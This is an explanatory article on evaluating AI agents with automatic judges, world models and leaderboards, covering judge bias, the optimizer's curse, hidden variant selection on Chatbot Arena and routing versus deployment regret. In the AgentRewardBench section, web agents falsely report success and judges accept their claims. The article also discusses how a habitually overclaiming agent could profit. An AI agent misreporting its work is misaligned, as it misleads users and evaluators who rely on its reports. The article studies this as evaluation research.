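Judges may also prefer answers from particular models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models that ranked answers to medical questions placed their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a preference for formatted text could disadvantage models trained on less formatted text.

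Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 pairs on which people had already voted. Kendall's correlation between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from .17 to .89. When there are no ties, this is the share of pairs of systems that the judge puts in the same order as the human votes, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. Three judges favoured systems from their own provider. The judge with the lowest correlation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, strongly favoured Anthropic's systems. Checking with a second judge doesn't always reveal such errors. The two judges closest to the human votes each got 22 of 23 clear comparisons right and got the same one wrong.

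A judge's overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines an automatic scorer that detects when language models invent facts about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The scorer had an F1 of .916, where 1 is perfect, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt's wording. On 300 matched cases, it measured a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, while the reference, a language model, measured 2.3 points.

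Correcting a judge with error rates measured on an earlier agent can increase the error in the estimated difference between agents. The correction divides the judged difference by the scaling factor, which also magnifies any bias that affects only the new agent. In Schultzberg's example, it would increase the apparent loss from .25 to .29 points. In Li's comparisons of coding agents, where the factors were much smaller, it raised the average error in a difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

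### When two policies share a world model's errors

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state and reward after each action. A team can run every candidate policy in it and use the predicted returns as scores. The model's errors occur at individual steps, so how much error two policies share depends on which states they visit.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, express this by defining an error b for each state and action:

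b = r − r̂ + γ × (V̂ after the real transition − V̂ after the predicted transition)

Here r is the real reward, r̂ is the predicted reward, and V̂ is the model's estimate of the policy's return from the next state onwards, averaged over the possible next states. Predicting the wrong next state matters only if the model assigns it a different value from the correct next state.

For a policy π, let E_π(b_π) be the average of this error over the states and actions that π visits in the real environment, with later steps counting for less. Then the true value minus the score is E_π(b_π)/(1 − γ). Subtracting the same expression for another policy μ gives:

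(v_π − v_μ) − (s_π − s_μ) = [E_π(b_π) − E_μ(b_μ)]/(1 − γ)

Suppose a model of a walking robot is accurate except that it predicts .10 too little reward for every step on a wet floor. With a discount factor γ of .9, it undervalues a policy that spends half its time on wet floors by .10 × .5/(1 − .9) = .50. If another policy also spends half its time there, the errors cancel when the two are compared. If the other policy spends only a tenth of its time there, the model undervalues it by .10, which gives it an unfair advantage of .40. An error that was the same at every step would cancel wherever the policies went.

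To turn this into a bound, choose any function c of states and actions to represent the error that the two policies have in common. If b_π is always within ε_π of c, and b_μ within ε_μ, then:

Error in the difference ≤ [ε_π + ε_μ + range(c) × D]/(1 − γ)

The range of c is its highest value minus its lowest. D measures how differently the policies behave. It is the largest difference between the shares of time they spend in any set of states and actions. In the wet-floor example, c can be the model's error, so both ε terms are 0. The range of c is .10, and D is .40 if the policies differ only in how much time they spend on wet floors. The bound is then .10 × .40/.1 = .40, which equals the actual error.

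A regret bound follows directly. The chosen policy has the highest score, so the estimated lead of the best policy over it is zero or negative. The true lead, which is the regret, can't exceed the error in that difference:

Regret ≤ B(best policy, chosen policy)

B bounds the error in the difference between the two policies. If every score is too high by the same amount, B can be zero, whereas the earlier bound of 2e grows with that amount. But a team can't simply calculate B, because it depends on how the real environment behaves and on which policy is best, so some real trials are still necessary.

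### Testing 90 policies in learned world models

Ariq and Ahmad tested these ideas on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure. For each task, they trained policies with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and PPO), using three random seeds each, and saved five checkpoints from every run. This gave 45 policies per task, or 990 pairs. They then trained a world model for each task on 500,000 recorded steps and ran every policy in it 128 times. They compared the predicted returns with those from 50 episodes in the original physics simulator, which served as the real environment.

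Kendall's correlation between the predicted and real rankings was .962 for the cheetah and .800 for the walker. If there were no ties, the models put about 98% and 90% of the pairs in the right order, respectively. The walker's ranking was good even though the model's highest predicted return was only 136.5 and the highest real return was 171.0.

Cancellation is measured here as the ratio of the error in each pair's difference to the sum of the two policies' separate errors. A ratio of 1 means that none of the error cancels, and 0 means that all of it does. For checkpoints from the same training run, the ratio was .674 on the cheetah and .106 on the walker. Both were below the limit of .7 set in advance, though the cheetah's ratio was only just below it.

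The ranking was therefore better for the cheetah, even though its errors cancelled much less. Its predicted returns covered almost the same range as its real ones, so it probably had less error to cancel.

Ariq and Ahmad expected errors to cancel more between similar policies, because these visit similar states. On the walker, the ratio did rise to .193 for policies trained with different seeds, and the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 4.4% to 19.1%. The pattern was reversed on the cheetah, with a ratio of .608 for different seeds, so similarity between policies does not reliably predict cancellation.

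A model that ranked policies well didn't always choose a good one. The researchers drew 200 random pools of policies at each pool size and chose the policy with the highest predicted return from each pool. As the pools grew from 8 to 32 policies, normalised regret fell from .0011 to .0001 on the cheetah but rose from .047 to .083 on the walker. A larger pool contains more policies that the model might overrate. But the pools overlapped and each task had only one world model, so we can't tell from this experiment how often regret would rise with other models.

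They then compared two ways of using a small number of real episodes. Their own method, RAVEL, starts from the world model's predicted differences and corrects them by the average error found in real trials. Successive halving uses only real trials, repeatedly dropping the worse half of the candidates. The table gives the normalised regret:

| Real episodes | Cheetah, RAVEL | Cheetah, real trials only | Walker, RAVEL | Walker, real trials only |
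|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .0004 | – | .0688 | – |
| 16 | .0031 | .0144 | .0322 | .0362 |
| 32 | .0031 | .0048 | .0189 | .0278 |
| 64 | .0001 | .0014 | .0183 | .0115 |

On the cheetah, choosing with the world model alone worked better than choosing from 64 real episodes, and correcting the model with only 16 episodes made the choice worse. On the walker, RAVEL did better than real episodes alone when there were few episodes, but worse with 64. Ariq and Ahmad aimed to halve the number of real episodes needed. By their measure, RAVEL reduced it by a factor of 1.33 on the walker and not at all on the cheetah. Fitted Q-evaluation, an off-policy estimator, did much worse than the world model, with regrets of .189 and .131.

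### Why matched trials did not help

RAVEL can start two policies from the same initial state, in the hope that the world model will make similar errors on both. If Dᵢ is the error for policy i in one trial, then:

Var(Dᵢ − Dⱼ) = Var(Dᵢ) + Var(Dⱼ) − 2 Cov(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)

Matching reduces the noise in a comparison of two policies only if their errors rise and fall together from trial to trial. The average correlation between the errors was .007 on the cheetah and .090 on the walker, and matching changed the standard deviation of the difference by less than 3% on both tasks. The policies soon moved differently and reached different states, where the errors were different.

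Errors in the estimated values of two policies can cancel on average without cancelling in single trials. Suppose a model undervalues each policy by 20 points on average, and each error varies independently across trials with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaged over many trials, the error in the estimated difference between the policies is close to zero, but in a single matched trial it has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

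RAVEL also rarely certified that its choice was the best. With 16 or 32 real episodes, it certified no choices on either task, and with 64 it certified 13.2% on the cheetah and none on the walker. Its confidence intervals contained the true differences more than 99% of the time, but in most comparisons they were too wide to show which agent was better.

In a final test, the researchers trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps inside the world model, which they kept fixed, to see what happens when policies adapt to its errors. Real returns fell by an average of 22.4 points on the cheetah and 28.5 on the walker. Predicted returns fell by only 4.6 and 17.5 points, so the model underestimated the losses. One cheetah policy lost more than half its real return while its predicted return rose slightly. For 30% of the cheetah policies and 20% of the walker policies, the model ranked the versions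 before and after the extra training in the wrong order.

### Shared error among attempts at one task

Shared error also cancels when one evaluator scores several attempts at the same task. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, study assistants that receive one user rating per task and then practise by making seven more attempts in copies of the workspace. A fixed copy of the language model turns the user's feedback into a list of criteria and scores every attempt against it. The scores tend to be too high, but the seven attempts share some of this error because they are scored against the same criteria.

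Suppose each score is the sum of the true reward, an offset b shared by all attempts, and a separate error no larger than ε in magnitude. The attempt with the highest score is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, however large b is. The offset also cancels in training, because the method compares each score with the group's average.

An error shared by all the scores cancels out, but an error in only some of them does not, which is a problem when scores come from two sources. Suppose the user correctly rates the original attempt at .60, while the model scores three practice attempts worth .50, .40 and .20 too high by .30 each. The average of the four scores is then .65, so training would discourage the original attempt even though it was the best. When Tan and colleagues mixed user ratings with the model's own scores, the original attempt scored below the group's average in 29 of the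 54 groups where it was clearly better than average.

Errors that the attempts don't share still affect the choice. In a test on 100 tasks with true scores from 0 to 100, the attempt with the highest estimated score was on average 2.3 points worse than the best one when there were two attempts, and 9.9 points worse when there were seven. With seven attempts, the selected one still averaged 50.2 points, compared with 29.9 for a random one. Without the user's feedback to guide the criteria, the gap between the selected attempt and the best of seven rose to 16.0 points.

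## Why does picking the highest score add to the problem?

An evaluator's scores can be right on average for every agent and still overrate the one a team chooses. When scores are noisy, the highest one usually belongs to an agent that is good but was also scored too high by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

In the simplest example, three options each have a true value of 0. The estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate and trusts that estimate will therefore expect 0.85 on average and get 0.

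With ten such options the highest estimate averages 1.54, and with a hundred it averages 2.51. The overestimate is proportional to the noise. A success rate measured over 100 trials can have a standard error of .04. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of ten equally good agents will seem about .06 better than it is, and the highest-scoring of a hundred about .10 better.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that shared error adds nothing to the expected overestimate if it averages zero.

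### Disappointment and regret

It is easy to confuse the overestimate of the winner, called disappointment, with the regret from choosing it. With a for the chosen agent and h for the best one, as before, regret is vₕ − vₐ, whereas:

Disappointment = sₐ − vₐ

In Smith and Winkler's example, the expected disappointment is .85, but the regret is always 0 because all three options are equally good. Adding more equally good options increases the disappointment but leaves the regret at 0. Model N has a disappointment of .95 − .80 = .15 and no regret. Model M, which chose agent 2, has a disappointment of .71 − .60 = .11 and a regret of .20.

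Both are positive on average when the options differ and the noise is large enough to hide it. Suppose the three true values are 1, 0 and −1, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give an expected disappointment of .54 and a 73% chance of choosing the best option. The middle option wins about 22% of the time and the worst about 5%, so:

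Expected regret = .22 × 1 + .05 × 2 = .32

The original paper had put the expected disappointment at .22. Smith and Winkler mention only an error in their simulation model, but they may have subtracted the true value of the best option, instead of the chosen one, from the winning estimate. That would give .54 − .32 = .22, and the other figures in the correction fit the same explanation.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms choose between versions of a product after an experiment, write the relation as an identity:

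(sₐ − vₐ) − (sₐ − vₕ) = vₕ − vₐ

The middle term is the winning score minus the true value of the best agent, h. If the scores are unbiased, this term is zero or positive on average, because the winning score is never lower than h's score, which averages vₕ. Expected regret therefore can't exceed expected disappointment. Regret can still exceed disappointment in a single choice, as it did in M's, and expected regret can exceed expected disappointment if the evaluator is biased.

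Real pools contain agents of different quality. Suppose their true values are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e. Write κ for the average highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is .85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Hu and Tang's model then gives:

Expected disappointment = κ × e²/√(s² + e²)

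The best agent's true value averages κs above the mean, and the chosen agent's averages κs²/√(s² + e²) above it. The difference is the regret:

Expected regret = κ × s × (1 − s/√(s² + e²))

With a mean true value of .50 and both standard deviations at .10:

| Agents in the pool | True value of the chosen agent | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .560 | .060 | .025 |
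| 10 | .609 | .109 | .045 |
| 100 | .677 | .177 | .073 |

Disappointment and regret both rise with the size of the pool, as regret did for the walker in Ariq and Ahmad's experiment. But the team with a hundred candidates still picks a better agent than the team with ten. Its regret is higher only because the best agent in the larger pool is better by an even wider margin.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

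Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the scores before using them, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The team starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how good agents of this kind usually are, and moves each score toward the prior's mean. For a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and a score s with standard error σ:

Posterior mean = m + w(s − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

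A noisier score has a smaller w and moves further toward the prior mean. If the prior is correct, the posterior mean is the average true value of agents with that score. Choosing the agent with the highest posterior mean then causes no disappointment on average, because the choice depends only on scores already used to calculate the posterior means.

If all the scores are equally noisy, w is the same for every agent and shrinkage doesn't change their order. In the pool of ten above, w is .5 and the highest score averages .718. Shrinkage lowers that average to .609, which is the chosen agent's average true value. The team gets a better forecast but chooses the same agent, so its regret is the same.

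Unequal noise can reverse the order. Suppose the prior has a mean of .50 and a standard deviation of .10. Agent A scores .70 with a standard error of .15, which is roughly what nine tasks would give. Agent B scores .65 with a standard error of .015, from about a thousand tasks. Then:

A: w = .0100/(.0100 + .0225) = .31, so the posterior mean is .50 + .31 × .20 = .56

B: w = .0100/(.0100 + .000225) = .98, so the posterior mean is .50 + .98 × .15 = .65

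B is the better choice, although A has the higher score. Under these assumptions, B has about an 84% chance of being truly better, and a team that chose A would lose about .09 on average. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the point that, when some estimates are much less reliable than others, the option with the top score can predictably be the wrong one.

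This reversal depends on the prior. If agents of this kind really average .80, A's posterior mean is .77 and B's is still .65, so a team that used the prior of .50 would have chosen B when A was the better choice. The two posterior means are equal when the prior mean is about .63. A wider prior can also favor A, and here it does once its standard deviation exceeds about .26. When all the scores are equally noisy, a wrong prior shared by every agent can't change their order, but it makes the forecasts wrong. With w at .5, a prior mean that is .10 too high makes every posterior mean .05 too high. If a team uses a separate prior for each developer, a mistake in one of them biases the comparison for or against that developer's agents, even when the scores are equally noisy.

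Shrinkage also matters when a team compares a new agent with one whose value it already knows. Suppose the current agent has a well-measured success rate of .65, and the highest score among ten new candidates is .718. The team should keep the current agent, because the top candidate's posterior mean is only .609.

Hu and Tang studied this decision in systems that improve themselves. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites, depending on the setting, were real improvements. In the main experiment, when 16 tasks were used for selection, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on 600 separate tasks. With 256 selection tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

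They also used a prior from earlier runs to predict the overestimate for instructions accepted in the first round. With 16 tasks, the prediction averaged 9.0 points and the observed overestimate averaged 9.1. The prediction was much less accurate in individual settings; on one task it was 7.0 points and the observed overestimate was 12.9. Such a prior improved the estimates of the gains, but over whole runs, using it to decide which instructions to keep did not beat keeping the higher-scoring version.

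Another way to get an unbiased estimate is to choose the winner on half of the trials and measure it on the other half. Because the second half played no part in the choice, its noise doesn't inflate the winner's estimate. But the choice then uses less data. In the earlier example of two agents with a gap of .05, halving the trials would raise the noise from .020 to .028 and the expected regret from .0019 to .0053. To minimise regret whenever the options differ, Berman and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimates, because these use all the data to find the winner. To estimate the winner's value, they recommend different methods depending on the size of the differences.

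A team that can run more trials can avoid this conflict by using all its data to choose and then testing the winner on new tasks. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 new tasks were enough to remove the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

### Private variants on public leaderboards

The model at the top of a public leaderboard has the highest of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, using results for 173 models on 500 tasks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the tasks, found the winner on that sample, and measured how much higher it scored there than on all 500. After rescaling for the smaller sample, the inflation was .90 percentage points, which would put the two tied leaders at 78.3% instead of 79.2%. The record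 had risen 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than .90 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from .09 to 3.86 points.

When the scores are unbiased, expected regret can't exceed expected disappointment, so the leader on SWE-bench Verified should be no more than about 0.9 points worse than the best model on average, for tasks of the same kind. That is fairly reassuring for someone choosing a model. The inflation is more of a problem for anyone who treats each new record as progress.

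Developers can also select among their own models before the public sees any score. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

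"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates the advantage of picking the highest-scoring variant indirectly, because the researchers couldn't see how Meta's variants had scored. It reports one simulation inconsistently. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

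Arena replied in *Our response* that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. Arena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each inflates the best score by about 11 points, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped.

Those intervals were about ±20 points. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10, and a 17-point difference between identical models is unremarkable. With the same standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. The organisers' figure of 11 points for 50 variants corresponds to a standard error of about 5. A developer's gain from luck therefore depends mainly on how many votes each variant receives.

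*Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers' technical note, separates this luck from the benefit of finding a variant that really is better, which the organisers consider part of a benchmark's purpose. That is a good defence of the developer's choice, because testing more variants usually leads to a better release, but it doesn't help a reader who compares developers. Suppose one developer publishes the highest score from 27 equally good variants, and that score is 20 points too high. If another developer submits a single model that is truly 10 points better, the weaker model will usually still rank higher. The error favours one agent, so a reader who trusts the ranking has a regret of 10 points.

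Arena has since changed its rules. In its reply, Arena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena instead introduced a "preliminary" label on September 18, 2025, for any model tested anonymously before its release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the label until there are "enough" fresh votes, with no fixed number. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to make every score public and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

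New votes remove the inflation completely only if the score excludes the votes the developer used to choose. If the score combines 3,000 of those votes with 2,000 new ones, an inflation of 20 points falls to about 12.

A fixed benchmark has no new votes to reduce the effect of luck on a score, but variants of one model answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, so they give a developer fewer independent chances of a high score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead has to be to count as evidence when the winner is the best of several hidden variants. In their examples, 27 related variants required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. Of the 394 leads they examined between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if no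 developer had tested hidden variants.

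## What does an agent's average hide about individual tasks?

A leaderboard gives each agent one average score, but agents with similar averages can be good at different tasks. An evaluator can predict every average exactly without helping anyone decide which agent to use for which task.

Suppose agents A and B work on two tasks that come up equally often, and a reward model gives each agent the same score on both:

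| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value of A | .90 | .30 | .60 |
| True value of B | .40 | .70 | .55 |
| Score for A | .60 | .60 | .60 |
| Score for B | .55 | .55 | .55 |

The model has no error on the averages. It also gives the higher score to A, the better agent overall, so a team that deploys one agent for everything has no regret. But a team that uses the model for routing, choosing an agent separately for each task, will pick A both times. On task 2, A succeeds at a rate of .30 where B would succeed at .70:

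Routing regret = [(.90 − .90) + (.70 − .30)]/2 = .20

Perfect routing, with A on task 1 and B on task 2, would succeed 80% of the time instead of 60%.

For any number of tasks T, with vᵢₜ for agent i's true value on task t and a(t) for the agent with the highest score on that task:

Routing regret = (1/T) Σₜ (maxᵢ vᵢₜ − v of a(t) on task t)

Measuring the error on each task separately would reveal the problem. The scores are off by .30 on both of A's tasks and by .15 on both of B's, an average absolute error of .225. These errors cancel out in the averages only because each agent's score is too low on one task and too high on the other.

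### When the mix of tasks changes

Those misses cancel only while the two tasks are equally common. If task 2 grows to 80% of the work, the true averages become:

A: .2 × .90 + .8 × .30 = .42

B: .2 × .40 + .8 × .70 = .64

A team that keeps A now loses .22. The model still predicts .60 and .55, so it still recommends A, and its errors on the averages have risen from zero to .18 and .09.

A smaller change is enough, since B becomes the better agent once task 2 makes up more than five ninths of the work, or about 56%. A team could recalculate the averages for the new mix from accurate scores for each task, but not from a model that has learned only the averages for the old mix.

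### How a reward model could learn only averages

Suppose a team trains a reward model to minimise squared error on recorded attempts by A and B, each marked as a success or a failure. The records contain many cues to which agent made the attempt, such as phrasing, formatting or the order of tool use. If the model can detect these cues but not whether the work is correct, its best prediction for each attempt is the success rate of the agent that made it. That gives exactly the scores in the table. New attempts by the same agents on the same mix of tasks wouldn't reveal the shortcut, because the averages would still match.

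How much the shortcut helps in training depends on how different the agents are. When a share p of attempts succeeds, predicting p for all of them gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). If the model ignores which agent made each attempt, its error for A and B together is .575 × .425 = .2444. Predicting each agent's own success rate lowers the error only to .2438, so the shortcut is hardly worth learning. But if one agent succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, recognising the agent cuts the error from .25 to .09. A model is therefore most likely to learn the shortcut when its training data mix very strong and very weak agents, especially if the records make it hard to see whether the work is correct.

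We can infer from this argument what training would reward, but not whether any particular reward model has learned it. The nearest evidence comes from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which compared automatic judgments of web agents with those of human experts. Language-model judges readily accepted an agent's own account of its work. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had the right product, and the judge agreed. Another agent falsely reported applying a search filter, and the judge repeated the claim.

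An agent that habitually reports success could gain from this on every task, whatever the quality of its work. But these judges had not been trained on the agents' success rates, so their mistakes aren't examples of the shortcut described above. Han and Kim also observed that some judges preferred their own provider's systems, but that doesn't establish the shortcut either.

A more direct test would compare a model's scores for one agent's successes with its scores for the same agent's failures. A model that relied only on the agent's identity would score both the same. Lù and colleagues report separate accuracy tables for individual agents, which could provide a similar test of their judges. But the tables for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3 repeat the figures for all agents combined, and include results for Llama 3.3 on a benchmark it was not run on.

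### The right order on every task, but the wrong agent

An evaluator can also be perfect for routing and wrong for deployment. Here are different scores for the same two agents:

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Average score | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .98 | .06 | .52 | .60 |
| B | .88 | .94 | .91 | .55 |

The evaluator correctly ranks A first on task 1 and B first on task 2, so routing each task to the higher-scoring agent has no regret. But B has the higher average score, and deploying it for both tasks loses .05 in average value compared with deploying A. A's true lead on task 1 is .50, which is larger than B's true lead of .40 on task 2, but the evaluator underestimates A's lead as .10 and overestimates B's as .88.

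Viola gives an example with three agents and three tasks in which the loss is larger. One evaluator ranks all three agents correctly on every task, so it has a perfect MMRV of 0. Yet it gives the highest average score to the agent with the lowest true average, and deploying that agent loses .20. The evaluator's correlation with the true values is only .171.

Two other evaluators in the same example have a correlation of about .954. The first picks the best agent on two of the three tasks and has a routing regret of .067, while the second never picks the best agent and has a routing regret of .200. A team would do better to ignore the second evaluator and always use the agent with the best true average, which loses .167 per task.

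An agent is undominated if no other agent does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Viola's theorem about deployment shows that when a statistic depends only on the order of the scores within each task, even a perfect value can't rule out that the evaluator deploys the undominated agent with the lowest average. Such statistics include the MMRV and the share of pairs in the right order.

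Scores can rank agents correctly on every task and still give the highest average to any undominated agent. Starting from perfect scores, we can pick any such agent and, on each task, add the same large bonus to its score and to the score of every agent that does at least as well there. The order on each task stays the same, because every agent above the chosen one also gets the bonus. The chosen agent gets the bonus on every task, but any agent with different results does worse on at least one task and misses the bonus there. If the bonus is large enough, better results on the other tasks can't make up for missing it, so the chosen agent has the highest average score.

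The scores in the table above come from this procedure, with B as the chosen agent. Both agents get a bonus of 4 on task 1, but only B gets it on task 2. Dividing every score by 5 then brings them back below 1.

Correct ordering protects against one mistake, which is deploying an agent that another agent beats on every task. The weaker agent gets a lower score on every task and therefore a lower average, so the evaluator never deploys it. In practice, this protection is often weak. In eight of the nine published tables of real outcomes that Viola examined, an evaluator with a perfect MMRV could still lose more than five points in deployment.

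The two evaluators of A and B also show why no single number can track both kinds of regret. The first has a routing regret of .20 and a deployment regret of 0, while the second has a routing regret of 0 and a deployment regret of .05. Any number that ranks one evaluator above the other will therefore have the order wrong for either routing or deployment.

### How task difficulty inflates a correlation

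Many validations report a pooled correlation, calculated over every combination of agent and task. It includes the differences between agents on the same task, which matter for choosing, and the differences between easy and hard tasks, which don't. With v̄ₜ for the average true value on task t and v̄ for the average over everything, the total variation splits into these two parts:

Σᵢₜ (vᵢₜ − v̄)² = Σᵢₜ (vᵢₜ − v̄ₜ)² + K Σₜ (v̄ₜ − v̄)²

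An evaluator that gives every agent the task's average success rate can't distinguish the agents. Its correlation with the true success rates is still the square root of the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks, which is close to 1 when tasks differ much more than agents do.

For example, suppose one agent succeeds at rates of .90 on an easy task and .20 on a hard one, and another at .80 and .10. Three evaluators score them:

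| Evaluator | Easy task | Hard task | Pooled correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both agents the task's average | .85, .85 | .15, .15 | .99 | depends on how the team breaks ties |
| Swaps the two agents' scores | .80, .90 | .10, .20 | .96 | .10 |
| Adds .50 to every score on the hard task | .90, .80 | .70, .60 | .95 | 0 |

The second evaluator always chooses the worse agent, for both routing and deployment. The third always chooses the better one but has a lower correlation because it overestimates how easy the hard task is.

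Calculating a correlation within each task and then averaging removes this effect. Viola tested how well each statistic ranks evaluators by their actual routing regret, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For translation metrics, the median agreement over 32 tables was .32 for the pooled correlation, .49 for the within-task average and .52 for the MMRV. The within-task average also did better than the pooled correlation for reward models and for choosing training data, but slightly worse for choosing network designs.

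### Web agents scored by rules and by a language model

The effects of task difficulty and task mix both appear in AgentRewardBench. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts by four agents at tasks such as online shopping and office administration. Six experts decided which attempts had succeeded. Two of the automatic evaluators were:

- The rule-based checker is the official scoring of the underlying benchmarks. It compares the result with a specification written for each task.
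- The language-model judge is GPT-4o. It reads the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and a text description of the final page, and then decides whether the agent succeeded.

Viola treats each benchmark as one task and uses the four benchmarks that all the agents attempted. The published success rates give these averages:

| Agent | Experts | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
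| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .383 | .224 | .412 |
| GPT-4o | .314 | .210 | .331 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | .258 | .249 | .309 |
| Llama 3.3 | .229 | .209 | .227 |

The judge picks Claude, as the experts do, and loses nothing. The checker picks Qwen and loses .125. The checker underrates every agent, but it underrates Claude by 16 points and Qwen by only 1, so most of the error doesn't cancel when the two are compared.

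The checker is often too strict about wording. When a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, it accepted only "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing that name. A rule like this favours agents that give bare answers over equally accurate agents that answer in full sentences.

Yet the checker looks better by precision, the main measure in AgentRewardBench. Experts agreed with 84% of the successes the checker reported, compared with 70% for the judge. But the checker found only 56% of the real successes, while the judge found 83%.

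The checker's pooled correlation with the experts is .931 and the judge's is .965. Both correlations come mostly from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The agents' average success rate is 58% on the easiest benchmark and 7% on the hardest, and 87% of the variation in the experts' table lies between benchmarks. An evaluator that gave every agent the benchmark's average would have a correlation of .9318, just above the checker's .9314.

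The loss also depends on the mix of tasks. A fifth benchmark, VisualWebArena, requires agents to understand images, so Llama 3.3 didn't attempt it. If we add it for the other three agents and count all five benchmarks equally, the checker still picks Qwen, and the loss is .113. If we count every task equally, VisualWebArena gets more weight because it has more tasks. The checker then puts Claude ahead of Qwen, by 20.4% to 19.5%, and the loss is zero.

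### Robot simulators

The robot validations that Viola recalculated also include evaluators that are much better for one kind of choice than for the other. In this table, "best single agent" is the average lost per task by using the agent with the highest true average everywhere, compared with perfect routing:

| Evaluator | Agents | Tasks | Pooled correlation | Deployment regret | Routing regret | Best single agent |
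|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, matched scenes | 6 | 4 | .941 | 0 | .017 | .097 |
| SIMPLER, averaged over variants | 6 | 4 | .834 | .087 | .197 | .097 |
| SIMPLER, against AutoEval's real trials | 6 | 4 | .450 | 0 | .415 | .255 |
| WorldGym | 3 | 17 | .785 | 0 | .012 | .024 |

SIMPLER runs robot policies in a physics simulator. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tried two ways to deal with the difference between simulated and real camera images. The first puts a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusts their textures to match. The second varies the scene's appearance widely and averages the results.

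The second method has a routing regret of .197, about twice the regret of using the best single agent everywhere. Li and colleagues explain that some policies are more sensitive to unrealistic images than others, and the variants look less like the real scenes. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded in simulation with the original robot-arm texture but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted textures. This kind of error lowers one agent's scores much more than another's.

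Matched scenes worked much better, but that result may not carry over to other agents and tasks. SIMPLER still gave the best agent the highest average score when checked against AutoEval's real trials, which used a different set of policies and tasks, but it lost .415 per task when used for routing. Even its success in deployment depended on having all six agents in the pool. With only two available, the team could lose as much as .36, depending on the pair.

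*WorldGym* (2025) introduced a method that replaces the physics simulator with a video model, which predicts what the camera will show after each action. The policy chooses its next action based on the generated images, so different video models can lead the same policy to act differently (*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, 2026). According to *World-Gymnast* (2026), a model that understands images and text judges each run five times, and the majority verdict determines whether the policy succeeded.

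WorldGym's correlation of .785 is well below the web-agent judge's .965. Yet on WorldGym's table of real outcomes, a correlation of at least .785 guarantees that the right agent is deployed. On the web agents' table, an evaluator with a correlation of .965 could still have a deployment regret of .155.

The number of tasks and the gaps between agents explain the difference. Suppose the best agent leads another by g on average over T tasks. As before, the cheapest way to reverse their order is to split the error equally between them, here on every task:

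Squared error needed = T × 2 × (g/2)² = Tg²/2

With 17 tasks and a large lead, this is more squared error than a correlation of .785 allows. Reversing the order on a single task requires a squared error of only g²/2, so routing regret can still be as high as .447 at the same correlation.

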